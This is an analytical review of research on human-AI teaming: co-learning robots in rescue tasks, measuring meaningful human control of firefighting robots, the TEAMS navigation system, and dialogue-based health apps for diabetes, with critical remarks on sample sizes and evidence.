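The Book let people change what the robot did. In *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (2022), Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues, including Neerincx, focused on what people understood about the robot. They ran a Wizard-of-Oz test with a computer-based search-and-rescue task. TNO's slides *Human-AI Co-Learning*, which appear to describe the same experiment, give the number of participants as 35.

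Each person did the task twice. Only the person could treat victims, and only the robot could clear rubble from the entrance to a building. In the first run, the robot behaved poorly because its knowledge was wrong or incomplete. A control group went straight to the second run. The other participants first reviewed a report of what the robot had known and intended when it acted, and then taught it a new rule and saw how the rule would change its behaviour.

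People who did the exercises learned what the robot had wrong and how to correct it, and they described its behaviour more accurately in the second run. But their teams did not perform better or collaborate more fluently.

An experiment with 35 people in two groups can reliably detect only a large effect, so this result alone would not mean much. However, van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, found the same in a follow-up without Neerincx. The exercises again improved participants' knowledge but not team performance. Participants appreciated the robot and interacted with it more than in the earlier study.

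Understanding a partner helps only if it changes a decision that affects the result. Someone may know exactly why the robot has chosen the wrong building and still have no better option than to wait for it to clear the door. The time available to apply that understanding may also matter. In the 2022 experiment, people had one run to use what they had learned, while players with the Collaboration Book could revise their entries over eight rounds.

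Verhagen studied what the robot should communicate. In the thesis, transparency means disclosing information, and explainability means clarifying that information, for example by giving reasons. A transparent robot might announce that it is going to the east room, and an explainable one would add that someone there is badly hurt. The added reason makes the message take longer to read, and it is useful only if the reader has a decision to make.

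Verhagen therefore also varied interdependence, the degree to which team members need each other's actions to succeed. Van Zoelen distinguishes hard dependencies, in which one partner cannot finish without the other, from soft dependencies, in which one can help the other but doesn't have to. In Verhagen's simulations, the effects of transparency and explanations on teamwork varied with interdependence. A result from a task in which people can ignore the robot may therefore not hold in one where they have to act together, so designers should be careful with general advice that robots ought to explain themselves.

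Another of Verhagen's experiments studied trust calibration, the process by which people adjust their trust in a machine to match its actual reliability. Poorly calibrated trust can lead people to follow a machine into mistakes or reject useful help. Verhagen measured both how much people said they trusted the machine and whether they relied on it appropriately. The thesis reports "first evidence" that interdependence affects calibration, and suggests that joint actions make it more accurate. One possible reason is that people who act together with a machine see its strengths and errors directly, while those who work separately see only the outcome.

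Centeio Jorge argues that a machine judging a person cannot go by skill alone, because people also choose whether to do a task, weighing the reward against the time and effort. In one of the studies, people wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences and willingness when little was at stake. When a task was urgent or a mistake would be costly, they put efficiency first. By that standard, a robot responding to an earthquake should not spend much time asking about its partner's preferences. Centeio Jorge adds that attention to willingness may make a collaboration more sustainable over longer periods, an effect that a short experiment would miss.

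### Teams and their best members

Hybrid intelligence is supposed to reach goals that neither people nor machines could reach alone. The obvious test is whether a team does better than either the person or the machine working alone. None of these experiments tested this. They compared one kind of team with another, such as teams with and without the Book, or people with and without the learning exercises.

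Van Zoelen considered a robot-only baseline for the virtual rescue task but ruled it out, arguing that partners in a team task depend on each other by design. This fairly describes the handover task, where the person may not get up to fetch the object, and the 2022 experiment, where each partner had a job the other could not do. But in such tasks, the team outperforms its members only because the rules prevent either of them from finishing alone. The tasks are therefore suitable for studying how partners coordinate, but they can't show that the partnership was worthwhile.

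In the virtual rescue, by contrast, the robot could move both large and small rocks, and one of its routines was to pick up everything. Some players were largely passive and let it do most of the work. A run with an idle person would therefore have been a rough but useful baseline. Van Zoelen suggested pairing the robot with a simulated person who follows fixed rules, which would help distinguish between what the robot learns from the task and what it learns from a particular partner.

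Three other researchers, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, compared people alone, AI alone and the two together in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combinations tended to beat that benchmark when people were better than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed more promise.

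The Delft and TNO experiments could not have been included in this analysis because they did not measure each partner working alone. The analysis does not show that their teams did worse than their best member, since most of the pooled experiments involved decisions rather than physical tasks with divided roles. But it means that nobody can assume they did better. The rescue rates that Kim and colleagues report give a specific reason for doubt, because the most successful entries were ones that required nothing from the person.

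The Centre's agenda defines hybrid intelligence by what the combination of people and machines can achieve, and these experiments provide almost no evidence on that. They do provide evidence on whether people understand their partner and trust it appropriately. A defender could reasonably reply that performance is the wrong standard. Verhagen and colleagues distinguish work on hybrid intelligence that centres on the technology from newer work that emphasises collaboration towards shared goals. On the second view, understanding and appropriate trust matter in their own right.

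### From small tasks to language-model agents

The robots in these experiments were simple even for their time. The virtual one chose among three routines, and the arm among seven movements. Language-model agents in 2026 can discuss a plan in ordinary language, so they need a special screen of boxes much less. They also have some general knowledge of what happens when someone pulls a rock from the bottom of a pile, the kind of common sense that was the person's main contribution in van Zoelen's task.

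Language models also adapt differently from Van Zoelen's learning robots, which changed their behaviour through rewards during the task. A language model in use usually keeps the same internal settings and adapts through the conversation and any notes it saves. The findings about how a robot's learning follows its partner's may therefore not apply to language models. The study by Kim and colleagues is closer to current practice, because the entry they loaded into the robot is in effect a saved note, which people can read and correct.

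The results about people, including the sudden changes of strategy, the preference for giving orders, and the gap between understanding a robot and doing better with it, are more likely to generalize, but they come from narrow samples. The players in the first virtual rescue experiment were about 25 on average, all had degrees in science or technical subjects, and took part from home with no lives at stake. Experienced rescuers might behave differently.

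The habit of giving orders did little obvious harm when the robot knew less about falling rocks than the player did. If the agent knows more, a person who directs every step may hold the team back, which would be consistent with the meta-analysis. Researchers can test this more easily than van Zoelen could, because a language-model agent can often attempt the whole task alone.

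## Studies of human control in firefighting and dialogue in health support

When an agent can do most of a task alone, someone must still be accountable for what it does. Verhagen studied this problem in firefighting, where a robot may have to choose between rescuing a victim and keeping firefighters safe, in the second half of the thesis that Neerincx supervised. Chen, whose thesis the Centre funded, studied how a conversation could correct health apps whose advice doesn't suit the user.

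### Measuring meaningful human control

Meaningful human control means that people keep enough control over an autonomous system to be morally responsible for what it does. The idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapons and has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. The tracing condition, also called traceability, requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person, such as a designer or operator, who understands how the system works and their own moral responsibility for it. Being able to stop a robot is hardly meaningful control if the operator doesn't realise that it is about to make a life-or-death decision.

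Verhagen tried to measure only traceability. One argument for leaving out tracking is that it can't show who is responsible. A person trapped behind a door gives anyone a reason to act, so a robot's response to that reason doesn't identify a particular person as responsible.

The measure was meant for cases where a firefighting robot searches a building and estimates how morally sensitive each decision is. The robot makes the less sensitive decisions itself and passes the others to a human supervisor, who can also take over any decision the robot has kept. The main danger is a miss, in which the robot wrongly keeps a sensitive decision and the supervisor doesn't step in.

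To develop the measure, Verhagen held one online focus group of about 90 minutes with five experts in meaningful human control, none of whom were firefighters. Two came from computer science and one each from engineering, law and human factors. The group debated six deliberately provocative statements.

The experts thought of control as a matter of degree and saw no sense in setting a threshold for it. They also warned against judging control by results, because a person in full control can still make a bad decision. They cared more about why a supervisor misses something. If the robot sends too much information, the design is at fault. If the supervisor cannot know that a decision is sensitive, it would be unfair to hold that person responsible, and the designer may be responsible instead.

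Verhagen then adapted an existing scoring method, the cascade approach, and added objective indicators to what had been a purely subjective score. The later experiment used five components:

| Component | Indicator | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Seven survey questions, for example on time pressure and comfort with decisions | Subjective |
| Involvement | Quiz about the situation while the task is paused | Objective |
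| Understanding of the agent | Quiz about the agent's behaviour while the task is paused | Objective |
| Interaction with the agent | Share of decisions in which the person intervened, or held back, correctly | Objective |
| Understanding of responsibility | Two survey questions on how responsible the person and the agent are | Subjective |

The final score is the lowest of the five, after conversion to a common scale. This prevents a strong sense of responsibility from making up for poor understanding, but it also hides the other four scores. In one of Verhagen's illustrations, an overloaded supervisor who understands the robot and the moral stakes very well but cannot intervene in time scores zero, while an inexperienced supervisor with mediocre marks on several components scores two. The overloaded supervisor has only one problem to fix, which is why the experts wanted to see all the component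 scores. A single focus group is weak evidence for a general measure, and Verhagen regards it as an open question whether the measure can be used outside this kind of firefighting team.

### Who makes the moral decisions

At the next stage, firefighters from the Rotterdam Fire Brigade, which already uses remote-controlled robots in buildings too dangerous to enter, told Verhagen which features of a fire matter most, such as the number of victims, the temperature and how long the building will stand. In a survey, 54 people then rated how morally sensitive they found various situations. Verhagen used their answers to build formulas that predict sensitivity on a scale from zero to six. The respondents also said how comfortable they would be with a machine deciding, and on average they went from comfortable to uncomfortable at a sensitivity of 4.2.

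In the experiment, 72 people recruited from the university and personal contacts each supervised two simulated robots, one after the other, in burning office buildings. Four kinds of decision came up: whether to search for victims or fight the fire, whether to put out a fire or evacuate someone first, whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire, and whether to send them in to rescue a badly injured victim. One robot passed every decision above 3.5 to the participant, about 71% of the total. The other passed on only those above 5.0, about 19%. Participants could take back any decision or hand one to the robot.

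Each participant also got one of three kinds of explanation. All three described the situation, the options and the predicted sensitivity. One contained only this, another added how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and the third added the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

People found the less autonomous robot more ethical and sincere, and they overrode its division of decisions less often. Verhagen concludes that people prefer more involvement over greater autonomy. The direct evidence for this is limited. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference between the robots, and of those, 22 preferred the less autonomous one, 11 preferred the other and 5 had no preference. The difference falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.08 on a sign test). The overrides are better evidence because they cover all participants, but people may have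 objected to particular decisions that the robot kept, without wanting more involvement in general.

People whose explanations showed the possible consequences also took back more decisions than those in the other two groups. With the more autonomous robot, they did so more often as sensitivity rose above about 4.1, while the other groups did not. Verhagen infers that they took on greater moral responsibility. This is plausible, but the overall link between explanation and behaviour was weak (Cramér's V of 0.09, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). In interviews with 22 participants, those who had seen consequences gave human control and responsibility as a reason five times, compared with four times among those who had seen feature contributions and none among those who got the basic message.

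### Feeling responsible and having control

The explanations of consequences had no significant effect on the control score, which suggests that feeling responsible is not the same as having control. Understanding of the agent was most often the weakest component (39% of cases), so a participant could intervene more and still get the same score. Among participants who saw consequences, interaction with the robot was rarely the weakest component (4% of cases, against 10% and 16% in the other groups), but operational control was the weakest more often. These participants may have acted more and felt more pressed for time.

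A person can accept responsibility without having the time or information to act on it. One of the five experts described the overloaded supervisor as a case of "operator capacity being lower than their responsibility". An explanation that only strengthens the sense of responsibility could make such a supervisor easier to blame without improving safety. Even in the range from 4.2 to 5.0, where the survey suggested a human should decide, participants took back only 27% of the decisions the more autonomous robot had kept.

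The control score was higher with the less autonomous robot, at 50.6 out of 100 against 46.9, but the scoring method partly favoured that robot. It passed every decision above 3.5 to the participant, so someone who never intervened would have got full marks for interaction. With the other robot, that person would have lost marks for every sensitive decision left to it. The mark for a correct intervention also depends on the 4.2 threshold, which reflects what made survey respondents uncomfortable. Verhagen acknowledges that there is no absolute standard for when a human should decide.

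### Steering a robot or choosing its destination

TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching) applies some of these ideas to a physical robot. Firefighters told Verhagen that navigation was their biggest problem, since steering by camera is hard in smoke. They were happy to identify victims and doors themselves, and they wanted a system that supports their decisions rather than a fully autonomous robot. TEAMS therefore automates the driving, while the operator identifies victims and doors and chooses where the robot goes.

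The operator looks at the robot's camera image and map, and marks any victims, doors and obstacles. The software then scores how attractive each nearby spot on the map is as a destination. It uses 22 rules of fuzzy logic, which work with graded categories such as "low" and "high" instead of exact cut-offs. A spot scores very high if the robot can reach it quickly and it is close to both a door and a victim, and very low if it is distant, the route is cluttered and there is an obstacle nearby.

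TEAMS offers the three best spots and explains them with a chart of the factors behind each score. It also shows the three worst spots for comparison. The operator picks one of the three best, the robot drives there while avoiding known obstacles, and the process starts again. Operators can hide parts of the explanation if there is too much on the screen.

Verhagen compared TEAMS with joystick steering, using a small robot, moving boxes as walls, and waste bins with sad faces as victims. Four lay people tried both systems for up to 15 minutes each, facing away from the course and watching a camera image blurred to imitate smoke. Another 26 only watched videos of the two systems.

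| Measure | Joystick | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| *Four people using the systems (medians)* | | |
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found | 75% | 33% |
| *26 people watching videos (means)* | | |
| Operator's workload (0–100) | 38.6 | 49.6 |
| Usability (0–100) | 64.6 | 47.0 |

The people who used the robot found the joystick frustrating and liked having TEAMS suggest destinations and drive the robot there. The viewers preferred the joystick and thought it would give the operator a better grasp of the situation. The only professional to judge the systems, a man with experience of remote-controlled firefighting robots, watched the same videos but agreed with the people who had used TEAMS. He still wanted the option of full manual control, because the three suggestions would not always be enough. He also pointed out that a crew may sometimes want to map the whole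 building before attending to victims, which would require different rules.

Verhagen concludes that showing lay people videos of a robot is a poor substitute for letting them try one. That seems right, since a viewer can't feel how hard the joystick is to use. But this doesn't show that TEAMS is better. The four users found fewer than half as many victims with TEAMS as with the joystick, which matters more in a rescue than how pleasant the system is. The joystick was also unusually clumsy, because each press moved the robot a short fixed step. A smoother control might have removed much of the frustration. With only four users, none of these differences is reliable. Verhagen has not yet put TEAMS on one of the fire brigade's own robots, and proposes tests with professionals at the brigade's training sites.

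### Dialogues that correct a health app

Decisions in health support usually have lower stakes, and the difficulty has more to do with the tracking condition, because an app can't respond to a user's reasons without information about those reasons. Chen proposes alignment dialogues, in which a support agent and its user correct the agent's model of the user.

Chen's example is Sarah, who has a demanding job and wants to get fitter. When she starts using an app, it asks about her goals, values and circumstances, and stores the answers in a user model. One afternoon it suggests a run and she ignores the suggestion. The app asks why she didn't go, because just recording a failure would not show whether the cause was the weather, a meeting or a change of mind. Sarah answers that she was stressed after work and wanted something lighter. The app adds this to the user model, so it can suggest a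 gentler activity after another stressful day. Her health coach could also use her answers to see what tends to stop her exercising between appointments.

Such a mismatch can arise because the model was wrong from the start, because something in the user's life has changed, or because the app reasoned badly from correct information. Behavioural data alone can't always distinguish these causes, and they don't show what the user would like to do.

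Chen began by asking a focus group to read dialogues as if they were the user. Questions about deeper values often made participants feel judged or guilty, and some found explicit mentions of their values annoying or passive-aggressive. This complicates the approach, because the agent needs information about the user's values.

In the next study, an online experiment with 234 people, each participant named a health goal and three situations in which they might not keep to it. Chen compared three kinds of dialogue: open-ended questions, more focused questions, and a structured version with multiple-choice answers. Participants felt that open questions gave a more complete picture of their reasons, but these took more effort and made the conversation less pleasant. Multiple choice was easier, but may miss reasons that the designers didn't think of. In their own words, participants brought up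 personal norms, trade-offs and how they expected to feel afterwards, none of which the agent had asked about. Chen therefore favours a mixture of open and multiple-choice questions. Because participants only imagined their lapses, the experiment can't show how people would react to the same questions after a real one.

Chen also studied how professionals could use the answers. Five healthcare experts discussed a storyboard in which an agent talks to people with type 2 diabetes between appointments and summarises the conversations for their carers. The experts thought the agent could help patients prepare for consultations and raise sensitive subjects, and might contribute to earlier diagnosis. They worried about privacy, rigid conversations, and an AI system making suggestions that should come from a clinician.

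A further experiment compared three ways of presenting a conversation between a user and an agent to someone like a lifestyle coach. Readers understood the user's situation most accurately from the original dialogue, but a list of summaries was quicker to use. An interactive chart fell in between. The researchers assumed that everything the user had told the agent was true and complete, which a real coach could not do.

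The project started before large language models were widely used, and the dialogue in Chen's final prototype follows fixed rules. A current model could ask one open question and follow up on a short answer, which might ease the trade-off between completeness and effort, but it would not remove the discomfort of explaining a lapse to a machine. Chen also warns that language models are hard to steer and can contradict themselves, so designers would still have to decide what the agent should ask and when.

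### The Centre's work on diabetes

The prototype is part of a larger effort at the Centre to support people with type 2 diabetes, for whom diet and exercise are a large part of treatment. The Social AI framework that Neerincx co-wrote in 2025 has the same setting, but he is not an author of the three publications below.

The starting point was a 2024 viewpoint article, *Hybrid Intelligence Supports Application Development for Diabetes Lifestyle Management*, by Dudzik and 14 co-authors, including Chen, Jasper van der Waa and Bart Kamphorst of Utrecht. They used an expert focus group to identify practical obstacles. They argue that designers of existing products start from the technology and underestimate how much patients depend on professionals and other carers. They consider hybrid intelligence a better starting point because it puts collaboration between patients and carers first. The article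 makes a case for a research programme but doesn't test whether the resulting products work better.

A later paper, *Collaborative hybrid intelligence platform CHIP* (Den Hengst, Alaka and Kamphorst, 2026), describes an open-source system for building and testing lifestyle-support conversations. Its authors work at the VU, TU Delft and Utrecht, and the Centre funded it. CHIP has six modules: a chat screen, a component that extracts facts from what the user types, a store for those facts, a reasoner, a component that writes the replies, and a log.

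If a user writes that she likes walking with friends, CHIP turns the sentence into a three-part statement (roughly, "user, likes, walking with friends") and adds it to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about that person. A separate graph holds general knowledge about diabetes. The reasoner uses both graphs to produce either advice or another question. Because the modules are independent, a researcher can replace one, such as the one that writes replies, without changing the rest. The reasons behind its advice are also easier to inspect than in a system that relies on a language model alone.

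So far, CHIP has mainly served other researchers. Chen and others used it to show that dialogue, fact extraction and reasoning could work together, and several master's students used it in their theses. Some of these theses were about detecting when patients misreport their diet or exercise. Misreporting is a problem for an app that relies on what people tell it, but Chen found that people already feel judged by questions about their values, and users who suspect that the app is checking for lies may say less.

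Den Hengst and colleagues say others could use CHIP to study whether it gives better recommendations or helps people keep to their treatment. They report no patient outcomes, such as blood sugar, weight or sustained changes in exercise. Chen's studies didn't measure these either.

### Why outcomes are hard to test

*A human-centered perspective on research challenges for hybrid human artificial intelligence* (2025) is a perspective article on user-centred design, written by ten contributors with funding from the Centre and TNO. It had no participants. It divides testing into three stages: simulation, the laboratory, and real use in a place such as a patient's home or a hospital. The work on firefighting and health support has not gone beyond the first two.

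At those stages, experts and users raised points that a performance score would not have revealed. Verhagen might have automated victim recognition if firefighters had not said that navigation was more urgent. The focus group may have kept Chen from building an agent that asked bluntly about values. But experts who approve a storyboard or video are predicting how a system will work, and firefighters or people who have lived with diabetes for years may not react as lay people do in a simulation.

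Better habits don't improve health in a simple way, and the result also depends on how patients use the system and on the people around them. The 2025 article therefore recommends studying how the support works in practice as well as whether health improves. A trial would need many participants over a long period, and the technology may be out of date by the time regulators approve the product. The choice of participants also matters, because most digital health tools have been tested on people who are richer and better educated than average, and an app that works for them may not work for someone who can't afford a gym or the recommended food.
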